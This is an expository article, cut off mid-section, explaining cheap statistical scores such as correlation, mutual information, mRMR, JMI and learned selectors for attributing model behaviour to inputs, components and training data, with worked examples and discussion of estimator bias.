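# Cheap Statistical Scores for Attributing Model Behaviour to Inputs and Training Data

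## What is being ranked, and what makes a score cheap?

Attribution in machine learning means assigning each of a model's inputs, internal parts or training examples a share of the responsibility for the model's behaviour. Behaviour is a measured quantity, such as the label a classifier predicts, the log-probability a language model assigns to a word, or a score for how flattering the model's replies are. For example, a lender whose language model has declined an application may want to know which fields of the form influenced the decision, and a developer whose chatbot has begun to flatter its users may want to know which training examples caused the change.

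The direct way to find out which inputs or training data caused a model's behaviour is to change one candidate at a time and record what happens. For a large model with many candidates, this soon takes too much computation. A cheap score is a statistic that ranks the candidates without retraining the model or testing each candidate separately. Correlation and mutual information are the simplest examples, and researchers were using mutual information to choose variables for classifiers by the early 1990s.

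### Inputs, components and training data

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by what receives the score. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as pixels, words or the fields of a form. Component attribution scores parts of the network, from single neurons to attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) and whole layers. Data attribution scores the examples the model was trained on. For models that learn from feedback, this last group also includes reward signals, which are numerical scores or human choices between two replies that push the model towards some outputs and away from others. The thing being scored may then be a property of the rewarded replies, such as their length, instead of a single example.

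Separate research communities study these objects, and Zhang and colleagues argue that they built much the same tools. All three use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are pixels or words in one community, training examples in another and neurons in the third. Testing a change to the training data takes more compute than testing a change to inputs or components, because the model has to be trained again rather than just run again.

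In every case, someone lists the candidates, fixes one behaviour Y, computes one score per candidate and sorts the list. The choice made at each step can change the result. For example, a field that shifts many borderline probabilities without flipping any decision will score zero if the lender measures the final decision, but may come near the top if the lender measures the log-probability of the word "declined".

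It also matters whether the ranking concerns one case or many. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a single prediction among the features of its input. Correlation and mutual information need a collection of records, because a single case contains no variation to measure. The ranking they produce describes the whole collection, so a field that decided one applicant's outcome may rank low across ten thousand applicants.

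### The formulas

Let X be the value of one candidate in each record and Y the behaviour. Li and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Selection*, a survey of ways to choose variables, build the information-theoretic scores from entropy, which is the average uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at anything else:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known:

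H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either. It is also symmetric: I(X; Y) equals I(Y; X), so the number contains nothing about which variable influences which. Conditional mutual information is what remains between X and Y once a third variable Z is known:

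I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Correlation is older and simpler. Pearson's coefficient, from 1896, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one:

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ(X) σ(Y))

Here cov is the covariance, the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, and σ is the standard deviation. Spearman's coefficient, from 1904, replaces every value by its rank and computes Pearson's coefficient on the ranks:

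ρ = r(rank X, rank Y)

Spearman's coefficient measures how consistently one variable rises with another, whatever the shape of the curve. *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test* (2020) notes that working with ranks makes it less sensitive to extreme values. The coefficient is also the usual way to compare two finished rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so the choice of method can change a ranking considerably.

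The scores can also disagree about a single candidate. Let X take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let Y be X squared. Y depends completely on X, yet both correlations are exactly zero because Y falls and then rises by the same amount. Mutual information is 0.92 bits, the whole entropy of Y. But mutual information has no sign, so a high value doesn't indicate whether Y tends to rise or fall as X increases. Li and colleagues add that these information scores work on discrete values, so an investigator must first bin any continuous variable. All the formulas also assume known probabilities. In practice, an investigator estimates them from a finite log, and estimation errors can change the ranking.

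### The cost ladder

How hard a score is to compute depends on how many times someone has to run or train the model and how much of the model they need access to.

| Rung | New work | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics on logged inputs and outputs | No model runs | Stored records |
| Random masking | As many queries as the investigator chooses, each informative about every candidate | Ability to send queries |
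| Gradients | A few passes through the model per input, for all candidates at once | The model's weights |
| Ablation of each candidate | At least one run per candidate per input | Queries for input fields, weights for components |
| Retraining | One training run per example, or many runs on random subsets | Training data and the means to train |

The scores that take the least computation only require counting. A lender with ten thousand stored applications of forty fields each can score every field in seconds on a laptop. Random masking hides randomly chosen parts of an input and records the model's output each time, so it needs new queries. But each query hides many fields at once and gives a little information about all of them.

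A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input or internal value changes slightly. One backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from output to input, gives the gradients for all candidates at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, gradient methods need one or a few passes, while methods that perturb features one at a time need at least one run per feature. For a single input, gradients therefore take less computation than a thousand masked queries. They are higher on the ladder because they require the model's weights, which the developers of most commercial models do not release.

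For internal components, ablation takes far more compute than a gradient approximation. In activation patching, a researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value it had on a different prompt, reruns the rest of the model and measures the change in output. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each needs its own forward pass. At a thousand passes a second, one prompt would take about a month. Attribution patching, the gradient approximation they study, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

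Methods that retrain the model need the most computation. Leave-one-out attribution removes one training example, retrains the model from scratch and compares the two models, then repeats this for every example. The datamodels method, which *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes step by step, trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear formula that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present. Exact Shapley values for training data would need a model for every possible subset, and even a hundred examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight, exist largely to avoid this retraining. The approximation in *TRAK* (Park and colleagues, 2023) has the same purpose, though it still averages over several models, each trained on its own random part of the data.

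A method that answers each question quickly can still require a lot of computation beforehand. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods for tracing a generated image back to training images. Four of them process only the new image for each question and answer in microseconds to a fraction of a second. Two others repeat training-side computation every time. The fast methods may still need one-off preparation and storage, so a reasonable choice could depend on how many images a team has to trace.

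### A copy that goes with the output and does nothing

The scores that take the least computation provide a weaker kind of evidence, which can be shown using a model with two inputs. Field A is a fair coin flip. Field B matches A 90% of the time, whichever value A takes. The model ignores B and outputs Y = A.

The entropy of Y is 1 bit. Knowing A removes all of it, so I(A; Y) = 1 bit. Knowing B leaves a 90–10 split, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so I(B; Y) is about 0.53 bits. Both the Pearson and the Spearman correlation of B with Y are 0.8. In a log with forty fields, where the other 38 are irrelevant, B would rank second, far ahead of the third. But flipping B in a record and rerunning the model never changes the output.

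Judea Pearl's causal notation distinguishes the two findings. With heads written as 1 and tails as 0, records where B is 1 have an average output of E[Y | B = 1] = 0.9. If somebody sets B to 1 in every record and leaves A alone, the average stays at E[Y | do(B = 1)] = 0.5. Observing B is informative because it reveals something about A, and setting B by hand removes that connection.

Conditional mutual information shows that B is the copy in this case. B adds no information about Y once A is known, so I(B; Y | A) = 0, while I(A; Y | B) is still 0.47 bits. This works only if the log contains A. If the lender's system passes A to the model but never stores it, B ranks first and no calculation on the stored fields will reveal the mistake.

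When one input is a perfect copy of another, even a complete log can't show which one the function uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the function returns its first input and the second input always equals the first. Each input has 1 bit of mutual information with the output, and none once the other is known. The paper shows that Shapley values give the irrelevant second input half the credit when the analyst fills in a missing input with values that usually accompany the inputs still present. If the analyst instead fills it in without regard to the other inputs, which amounts to an intervention, the irrelevant input receives zero credit.

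B's score is still correct, and B is useful for forecasting the model's decisions from partial records. The mistake is to treat the score as evidence that B causes those decisions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on language models often makes this mistake. For example, if a pattern of activations in one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a harmful request, a researcher may say that refusal can be read off from that layer. To say that the layer causes refusal, the researcher has to change the activations and see refusals change, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that causes both the pattern and the refusal.

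*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a split between two models that handle both images and text. A probe, a small classifier fitted to a model's activations, detected the information of interest in both. Intervening along a single direction at the probed layer had an effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B and −7.3 points in BAGEL, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

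### Why people use the weaker evidence anyway

People who use these scores often have little choice. A customer of a commercial model can send prompts and read replies, and an auditor may have only last year's logs from a version that the developer has since withdrawn. Neither can compute gradients, patch a neuron or retrain anything. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that anyone with sampling access can edit the prompt and run the counterfactual directly, so the customer can do this, but the auditor, with no model to query, can't. For a lender's form with forty fields, the test takes forty extra queries per application, and a lender who can afford them on a decent sample of cases has little reason to stop at correlation.

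The other difficulty is the number of candidates. Forty fields allow forty single edits but about a trillion combinations of edits, and there can be millions or billions of neurons or training examples even before counting combinations. Here the cheap score serves to screen candidates. Kramár and colleagues rank all the nodes by attribution patching's gradient estimate, then measure each node's effect by actual patching, starting from the top of the list. Investigators usually care about a few large effects, so the second stage stays short.

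Running some of the exact tests across the whole list can work better than running them all at the top. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors of the gradient estimates on a given prompt tend to share one sign. They therefore ran some exact tests on a sample from the whole range of estimates and shifted all the unmeasured ones by the median error in that sample. On the model Gemma-2-9B, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to test only the largest estimates.

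This kind of screen can remove false positives, because a candidate like B will fail its test. But it never tests candidates that the score wrongly ranked near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues found two classes of such misses in attribution patching. They added a check that patches random subsets of the nodes below the cut and uses the results to put a statistical bound on how large an undetected effect could remain among them.

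## How do feature selection methods score features?

Feature selection means choosing which variables to give a predictor. A gene study may have ten thousand measurements per patient but fewer than a hundred patients, and many of the measurements are irrelevant or redundant. Researchers devised scores to sort such variables long before anyone applied them to language models, and attribution methods that need little compute reuse those scores with few changes.

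*Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* (Brown, Pocock and colleagues, 2012) divides feature selection methods into wrappers, embedded methods and filters. A wrapper trains a classifier on different subsets of features and compares the results. An embedded method chooses features while training a particular type of model. A filter computes a statistic from the data without training a predictor, so it is the fastest of the three and the least likely to overfit. Filters are also the easiest to adapt to attribution, because an investigator can replace the labels with a model's logged outputs.

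### Scores for one feature at a time

The simplest filter ranks features by the absolute value of their correlation with the target and keeps the top k. It can compete with more complex methods. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, point out that several top participants in a 2003 feature selection competition used it.

Correlation misses a relationship that falls as much as it rises, such as Y = X² for the values −1, 0 and 1. Mutual information detects any dependence between a single feature and the target. But the investigator has to estimate many more probabilities to calculate mutual information, and its estimates from short logs tend to be too high.

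For words, it can be useful to score one pair of events instead of two whole variables. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks applied to word associations around 1990, compares how often a word w and an outcome y occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [ p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is the average of pointwise mutual information (PMI) over all combinations of values. Unlike mutual information, PMI has a sign, so a word that is rarer in refused requests than elsewhere has a negative score. But PMI between a word w and an outcome y equals log₂ [ p(y | w) / p(y) ], so the word's own frequency has no effect on it. Suppose a chatbot refuses 500 of 10,000 requests. A misspelt word that occurs in only one request, which is refused, has a PMI with refusal of 4.3 bits. The word "explosive" occurs in 400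 requests, of which the chatbot refuses 300, and has a PMI of 3.9 bits. PMI therefore ranks the misspelling higher based on a single request. Mutual information between each word's presence and refusal reverses the order, with about 0.0004 bits for the misspelling and 0.11 bits for "explosive".

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005, needs no bins. It relies on a kernel, a function that turns two values into a similarity. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which is 1 for equal values and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The investigator computes the similarity of every pair of records in X, does the same in Y, subtracts the row and column averages from both tables, multiplies the tables entry by entry and averages the products:

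HSIC = (1/n²) trace(K H L H)

Here n is the number of records, K and L are the two tables of similarities, and H is the matrix that subtracts the averages. HSIC is large when records that are alike in X are also alike in Y. With suitable kernels, such as this one, it is zero only when X and Y are independent, a property used in *Sparse minimum Redundancy Maximum Relevance for feature selection* (Naylor, Poignard and colleagues, 2025). For the squared example, HSIC is about 0.014. This value is not in bits and changes with the width of the kernel, so it is useful only for comparing features scored in the same way. The n² comparisons also become slow for long logs. The method's main advantage is that X can be anything for which there is a sensible measure of similarity, including an image or a record of which parts of an input were hidden.

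Relief, which Kenji Kira and Larry Rendell published in 1992, works through neighbours. It takes a random record and finds the closest record with the same label (the near-hit) and the closest with a different label (the near-miss). It then updates the weight of every feature:

W ← W − (x − x_hit)² + (x − x_miss)²

Relief raises a feature's weight when the feature differs between neighbours with different labels, and lowers it when the feature differs between neighbours with the same label. The score is the average weight over many records. Relief detects the squared relationship because records at −1 and 1 have their nearest neighbour with a different label at 0. However, it scores every copy of a good feature highly, and a small sample can make its scores unreliable because the nearest neighbour may be quite far away. Zhang, Ding and Li dealt with the copies in gene data by choosing candidate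 genes with a variant, ReliefF, and then removing the redundant ones with a second method, described below.

### Two features that matter only together

Suppose a model flags an application when the applicant has ticked exactly one of two boxes, a rule called XOR ("exclusive or"). Each applicant has a 50% chance of ticking each box, independently of the other.

| Box 1 | Box 2 | Flag | Share of applications |
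|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 25% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 25% |

Among applicants who ticked box 1, the model flags half. Among those who left it blank, the model also flags half. Box 1 is therefore independent of the flag, and so is box 2, but the two boxes together determine the flag completely:

I(Box 1; Flag) = 0, I(Box 2; Flag) = 0, I(Box 1, Box 2; Flag) = 1 bit

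Any statistic that compares one box with the flag and ignores the other box must be zero here, however many records the log contains. Relief avoids this problem because it uses all the features at once to find a record's neighbours. A record's nearest miss differs from it in exactly one of the two boxes, so both boxes gain weight.

| Score | Y = X² | One box of the XOR pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 |
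| Mutual information | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| HSIC with a Gaussian kernel | Above 0 | 0 |
| Relief | Above 0 | Above 0 |

The scores are both exactly zero only because the split is even. If applicants tick box 1 in 60% of cases, box 2 has a mutual information of 0.03 bits with the flag, while box 1 still has none. Real interactions often produce small scores like this, which are easy to miss among forty noisy fields. An investigator who suspects an interaction can score pairs of fields directly. Forty fields make only 780 pairs, but they make 9,880 triples, and the number keeps growing quickly as the groups get larger.

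### Minimum redundancy maximum relevance

Single-feature scores also fail in the opposite direction, by ranking several versions of the same information at the top. Chris Ding and Hanchuan Peng proposed minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR) for gene data in 2003, and Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information criteria of max-dependency, max-relevance, and min-redundancy*, developed the theory. A feature's relevance is its mutual information with the target. Its redundancy is its average mutual information with the features already selected. If S is the set of selected features and |S| is their number, a candidate X has the score

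mRMR(X) = I(X; Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(X; Xⱼ), summed over every Xⱼ in S

The algorithm is greedy, which means that it makes the best choice available in each round and never goes back:

1. Estimate the relevance of every feature and select the highest.
2. For each remaining feature, estimate its mutual information with every selected feature and take the average.
3. Subtract that average from the feature's relevance and select the feature with the highest result.
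4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has the required size.

Each round adds one feature to the set, so the program computes overlaps only with the newest feature and reuses stored values for the rest. For 40 features, it computes 40 relevance estimates and at most 780 overlaps.

Suppose a lender's log has three fields with the following invented values, in bits:

| Field | Relevance | Overlap with annual income | Score in round 2 |
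|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | 0.50 | – | Selected in round 1 |
| Monthly pay | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03 |
| Existing debts | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |

Ranking by relevance alone puts annual income first and monthly pay second. mRMR also puts annual income first, but it ranks existing debts second, with a score of 0.10 against 0.03 for monthly pay. Monthly pay is nearly as informative as annual income, but it scores lower under mRMR because it mostly repeats the same information.

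If monthly pay and existing debts overlap by 0.06 bits, the score of monthly pay in the third round is 0.48 − (0.45 + 0.06)/2 = 0.225. This is far higher than its score in the previous round, and higher than the score at which existing debts was selected. The overlap with annual income has not changed, but it counts for half as much because the selected set now has two members. An mRMR score therefore has a meaning only within its round, and printing the scores next to the features as if they were shares of responsibility will mislead the reader.

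A second version of mRMR divides relevance by redundancy instead of subtracting. It selects the same feature in this example, because 0.20/0.10 is 2.0, which is larger than 0.48/0.45, or about 1.07. The two versions often disagree on real data. Ebiele and colleagues found that only 7 of the 28 studies they examined had tried both, and that neither version was reliably better.

### What the criteria approximate

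By 2011 researchers had published at least seventeen scores of this type, most of which they designed by hand by combining relevance and redundancy terms. Brown and colleagues derived a score from a single objective and showed which assumptions reduce it to the published scores.

The objective is the conditional likelihood, the probability that a predictor q gives to the observed values of Y when it receives only the selected features S. With enough records, the average negative log-likelihood is the sum of three quantities:

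E[ log ( p(y | x_S) / q(y | x_S) ) ] + I(X_rest; Y | S) + H(Y | X)

The expectation measures how badly the predictor uses the features it has. The conditional mutual information measures what the left-out features, X_rest, would still add. The conditional entropy is noise that no choice of features can remove. Only the conditional mutual information depends on the selection and not on the predictor, so a filter should make it as small as possible. A greedy filter does this by adding, in each round, the candidate X with the highest I(X; Y | S).

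Estimating that quantity directly soon becomes impossible. With ten yes-or-no features in S, a yes-or-no candidate and a yes-or-no target, there are 4,096 combinations of values, and the log needs several examples of each. The published scores avoid this by looking only at pairs of features. An identity shows what they have to approximate:

I(X; Y | S) = I(X; Y) − I(X; S) + I(X; S | Y)

The last term, which Brown and colleagues call conditional redundancy, is the overlap between the candidate and the selected features among records with the same value of Y. It is added to the score, so a feature that correlates with the selected ones can still be worth adding if the correlation is stronger within each class than overall. XOR is the extreme case. Once box 1 is selected, box 2 has a relevance of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a conditional redundancy of 1 bit.

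Brown and colleagues then assume that the selected features are independent of one another given the candidate, and remain so given the candidate and Y. The terms for the whole set S now break up into sums over pairs:

J(X) = I(X; Y) − β Σ I(X; Xⱼ) + γ Σ I(X; Xⱼ | Y)

Under this assumption alone, β and γ are both 1, which gives a criterion called CIFE (conditional infomax feature extraction). If any two features are also independent among records with the same Y, the last sum is zero, which gives MIFS (mutual information feature selection), which Roberto Battiti proposed in 1994. If any two features are independent overall as well, only relevance remains, and features are ranked by their mutual information with the target.

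The mRMR criterion also leaves out the last sum and sets β to 1/|S|. Brown and colleagues interpret this value of β as a growing confidence that features are independent as the set gets larger. They conclude that Peng and colleagues were wrong to describe mRMR as equivalent to maximising the joint dependence between the selected features and the target, because mRMR has no conditional redundancy term.

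Joint mutual information (JMI), which Howard Yang and John Moody proposed in 1999, restores that term. Its original definition adds up the information that the candidate gives about Y when paired with each selected feature in turn:

JMI(X) = Σ I(X, Xⱼ; Y), summed over every Xⱼ in S

The JMI score can be rearranged into the general formula with β and γ both equal to 1/|S|, apart from a constant and a scaling factor that don't affect which feature scores highest. In the lender's example, suppose annual income and monthly pay overlap by 0.45 bits across all applications but by only 0.30 bits among applications with the same outcome. Monthly pay then scores 0.48 − 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.33. If the overlap between existing debts and income is 0.10 bits in both cases, existing debts score 0.20. JMI would therefore select monthly pay second, whereas mRMR selected existing debts. When the set contains only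 one feature, the JMI score equals the conditional mutual information. The conditional term also favours suppressor variables, which carry no information about the target on their own and help only by cancelling noise in another feature.

Conditional mutual information maximisation (CMIM), from François Fleuret in 2004, replaces the average with the worst case:

CMIM(X) = min I(X; Y | Xⱼ), over every Xⱼ in S

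The difference between JMI and CMIM matters most when S is large and contains a duplicate of the candidate. Suppose S has twenty features, one of which is an exact copy of the candidate, while the other nineteen are unrelated to it. The candidate adds no information, and its CMIM score is zero. Its JMI score is still 95% of its full relevance, because JMI averages over all twenty features and only the copy lowers the score. But because CMIM takes a minimum, one badly estimated pair can eliminate a good feature.

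### Which criterion works best?

Brown and colleagues compared nine criteria on 15 datasets. They drew 50 random resamples of each dataset, selected features with each criterion, and measured the accuracy of a classifier that gives each record the majority label of its three nearest records. The table gives each criterion's average rank for accuracy, where 1 would mean it was the best on every dataset.

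| Criterion | β | γ | Average rank out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMI | 1/\|S\| | 1/\|S\| | 2.6 |
| mRMR | 1/\|S\| | 0 | 3.6 |
| CMIM | Not a weighted sum | Not a weighted sum | 4.5 |
| Relevance alone | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| CIFE | 1 | 1 | 5.9 |
| MIFS | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |

CIFE makes fewer assumptions than mRMR but did worse in the experiments. CIFE and MIFS sum their redundancy terms, so the total can grow with every feature added while relevance stays the same size. After a few rounds, the program chooses features mainly because they differ from those already chosen, whether or not they are related to the target. Dividing by |S| prevents this, and it mattered more in the experiments than including the conditional term.

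JMI ranked first, but at 99% confidence it beat only MIFS and a criterion with β = 0 and γ = 1. The results were less clear on five gene datasets with fewer than a hundred patients each, and on one of them the best and worst criteria differed by three patients. Relevance alone was the most stable criterion, choosing the most similar sets of features across resamples, followed by JMI.

A more recent version of mRMR removes the need to decide in advance how many features to keep. Naylor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a weight θ of zero or more, and find all the weights together by minimising

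−Σ θₖ D(Xₖ, Y) + ½ Σ Σ θₖ θₗ D(Xₖ, Xₗ) + a penalty on large weights

D is a measure of dependence such as HSIC. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, which removes those features. With the simplest penalty, of strength λ, a feature can be dropped only if its dependence on the target is no greater than λ plus its weighted overlap with the remaining features. This condition makes explicit an effect that also occurs in mRMR, where a highly relevant feature can be dropped because it overlaps with others.

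The remaining features then go through a knockoff filter, which creates an artificial copy of each feature that keeps the correlations with other features but has no link of its own to the target. A real feature has to score higher than these copies to stay in the set. The user chooses an acceptable share of false discoveries instead of a number of features. Naylor and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as an established HSIC-based method and selects fewer features.

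It is hard to judge how much newer filters improve on older ones, because their inventors choose the tests. Ebiele and colleagues examined 28 studies published between 1994 and 2025, which they estimate are about half of the studies that introduced a new filter method. For each study they calculated a win rate, the percentage of datasets on which the new method beat every competitor. If a study reported several set-ups, they recorded the one most favourable to the new method.

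| Period | Average win rate | Average number of datasets | Average number of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 100% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 2010s | 75.7% | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 2020s | 68.5% | 11.0 | 7.7 |

The average win rate over all periods was 78%. New methods seem to win less often when they are tested on more datasets and against more competitors, which would fit the suspicion that small comparisons make them look better than they are. But the tests became larger over the same decades in which the competing methods improved, and these figures can't show which change explains the lower win rates. A regression on the numbers of datasets, competitors and new methods explained 33% of the variation in win rates. With about 25 usable studies, three unrelated variables would explain about 12.5% by chance.

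The choice of datasets can also affect a method's reported accuracy. Only 4 of the 28 studies included nci9, a difficult cancer dataset with nine classes. In one 2024 study, leaving out nci9 would have raised the new method's average accuracy by 3.66 percentage points.

Only six studies checked whether the new method did better than using all the features, and in those it did so on 73.6% of datasets on average. This figure, from Ebiele and colleagues' own table, doesn't support their conclusion that most new filters fail to beat the full set. They recommend, more convincingly, that every evaluation include both the full feature set and the plain top-k list from a single-feature score.

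### When the target is a model's output

All of these tests check whether a predictor trained on the selected features is accurate. In attribution, the predictor already exists, and the investigator wants to know which features its outputs depend on.

Using feature selection scores to explain a model first requires changing the target from the true label to the model's output. A feature's mutual information with the label indicates how useful the feature could be to a model, while its mutual information with the output indicates how closely the model's outputs follow it. Suppose a lender's model marks down applicants from certain postcodes, although postcode has no relation to repayment. Postcode's mutual information is zero with repayment but positive with the model's decisions, so an auditor needs the second score. When a model is accurate, the two scores may barely differ. *Correlation-Aware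 Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven scores, including these two, and measured how accurate predictions were with only the eight top-ranked features. The average accuracy was 0.731 for mutual information with the label and 0.729 for mutual information with the prediction.

If the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the log contains the whole input, then H(Y | X) in Brown and colleagues' formula is zero. The logged features together then determine the output completely, so any uncertainty the selected features leave about the output is a sign that the selection has left something out.

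The redundancy penalty causes more trouble, because it is meant to produce a short list, which can omit inputs that the model uses. Suppose the lender's model estimates yearly earnings as the average of annual income and twelve times monthly pay. The two figures agree on almost every form, so monthly pay adds almost no information in the log once annual income is known, and a criterion that penalises redundancy ranks it near the bottom. But if an applicant overstates monthly pay by $100, the model's estimate of yearly earnings rises by $600.

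Without the penalty, monthly pay ranks second, which is right for this model because the model uses it. But it would also rank second for a model that ignores it, as the copied coin flip did. The penalty hides the field in both cases. An investigator can partly avoid this by giving correlated fields one relevance score as a group, then editing each field separately to see which ones the model uses.

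Sengupta and colleagues built a score partly for this situation. ExCIR, the explainability through correlation impact ratio, is a relative of correlation that compares each feature with the model's output. It subtracts from each variable the midpoint between its lower and upper quartiles, which extreme values affect less than they affect the mean. It then multiplies the centred feature x̃ by the centred output ỹ in every record:

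CIR = ½ (1 + Σ x̃ỹ / Σ |x̃ỹ|)

A score of 1 means that the feature and the output are always on the same side of their midpoints, 0 means that they are always on opposite sides, and 0.5 means that the two tendencies cancel. Changing the units of either variable doesn't change the score. A group version adds up the products for all members of a group before taking the ratio. Once the quartiles are available, the calculation needs a single pass through the log. In one test it took 0.17 seconds, compared with 24.89 seconds for SHAP, which approximates Shapley values with many model queries.

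A feature that consistently lowers the output gets an ExCIR score close to 0, so sorting from high to low puts a strong influence at the bottom of the list. Distance from 0.5 is the better measure of strength. ExCIR also misses the same symmetric curves as correlation. For X = −1, 0, 1 and Y = X², for example, the products cancel and the score is exactly 0.5. Sengupta and colleagues report a score of 0.0046 for a wave-shaped relationship and treat it as a failure to detect dependence. Under their formula, that score would mean an almost perfect negative relationship, so the test may have used a different version of the score.

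The rest of the evidence is mixed. Sengupta and colleagues tried ExCIR on 29 benchmarks and report that using 20% to 40% of the records usually reproduces the full ranking. But in their list of the datasets with the best agreement, the values fall from 1.00 for the first dataset to 0.26 for the fifth. In one test, ExCIR's ranking was close to SHAP's, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.82 (based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, with 1 being perfect agreement). When the true importances were available, the coefficient was only 0.29.

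ExCIR also came last of the seven scores in the test with eight features, with an average accuracy of 0.622. The best score, which uses statistics from inside a tree-based model, reached 0.769. Results varied widely between datasets, so ExCIR may do better on some of them. In a test with a hidden common cause, ExCIR gave two features scores of 0.997 and 0.999. Sengupta and colleagues state that the score describes associations, not causes.

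### Networks that learn to select

A filter gives one ranking for a whole log. In 2018 Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced L2X, short for "learning to explain", which selects features for each case separately and still uses mutual information as its objective. It trains two neural networks together. A selector reads the whole input x and chooses k features, and a predictor receives only those features and tries to reproduce the output of the model under study. The aim is to choose the subset S that maximises I(X_S; Y), where X_S stands for the values of the chosen features. Nobody can compute that quantity exactly for a large input, so the training maximises a lower bound:

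I(X_S; Y) ≥ E[ log q(Y | X_S) ] + H(Y)

Here q is the predictor's estimate. H(Y) doesn't depend on the selection, so a selection that allows better predictions raises the bound. Training takes some time, but each new explanation then needs only one pass through the selector.

INVASE, which Jinsung Yoon and colleagues published in 2019, lets the number of selected features vary from case to case. Its selector gives each feature a probability of being selected, and the training objective penalizes each selected feature. A predictor receives only the selected features, while a third network receives the full input, and the selector learns from the difference between their errors. Because the selectors in both methods use the entire input, they can find XOR pairs that every single-feature score misses.

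That same ability means that a selector trained together with its predictor can encode the prediction in its choice of features, as Neil Jethani and colleagues showed in 2021 in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. Suppose a selector can reveal only one field of a loan application to the predictor. It uses the whole form to predict the model's decision, then reveals the applicant's phone number if the model will decline the application and the email address if the model will approve it. The predictor learns that a visible phone number means "declined". Its accuracy is perfect, but the model never used either of the fields given as explanations.

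The lower bound doesn't reveal this problem, because the predictor is trained only on the subsets that the selector chooses. It can therefore learn from both the values of the visible features and which features are visible. Training favours a high I(X_S, S; Y), although the investigator wanted only the information in the values. High accuracy on the selected features is the usual evidence that an explanation is faithful, but it doesn't show which source the predictor used.

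Jethani and colleagues propose training the predictor separately, on random subsets of the features. The choice of visible features then contains no information about the input, so the predictor has to learn from their values. Their evaluation method, EVAL-X, uses such a predictor to check finished explanations, and detected selectors that had encoded the prediction. Their explanation method, REAL-X, uses the same type of predictor to train the selector. In the loan example, a predictor trained this way would have seen phone numbers on both approved and declined applications, so revealing a phone number would no longer help the selector.

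## How far do estimator bias and noise change a ranking?

The simplest estimate of mutual information, the plug-in estimate, treats the frequencies observed in a finite log as the true probabilities. It is too high on average, and more so for fields that can take many values. An irrelevant field with many values can therefore rank above a relevant field with few.

### How an irrelevant field gets a high score

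Even when two variables are independent, the frequencies in a finite log almost never match independence exactly. Because mutual information can't be negative, nearly every chance deviation gives a score above the true value of zero.

The size of the excess follows from a bias in entropy. Let p be the true probability of one value and p̂ its observed share of N records. The curve −p log p bends downwards, so errors in p̂ lower the result on average. The curve's second derivative is −1/p, and the variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/N. Half the product of the two is −(1 − p)/(2N), and adding this up over r possible values gives

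bias of H(X) ≈ −(r − 1)/(2N)

Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where the joint entropy H(X, Y) treats each combination of values as a single value. If Y has s values, there are rs combinations, so the joint entropy has the largest bias, and the formula subtracts it. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three biases into

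bias of I(X; Y) ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) nats

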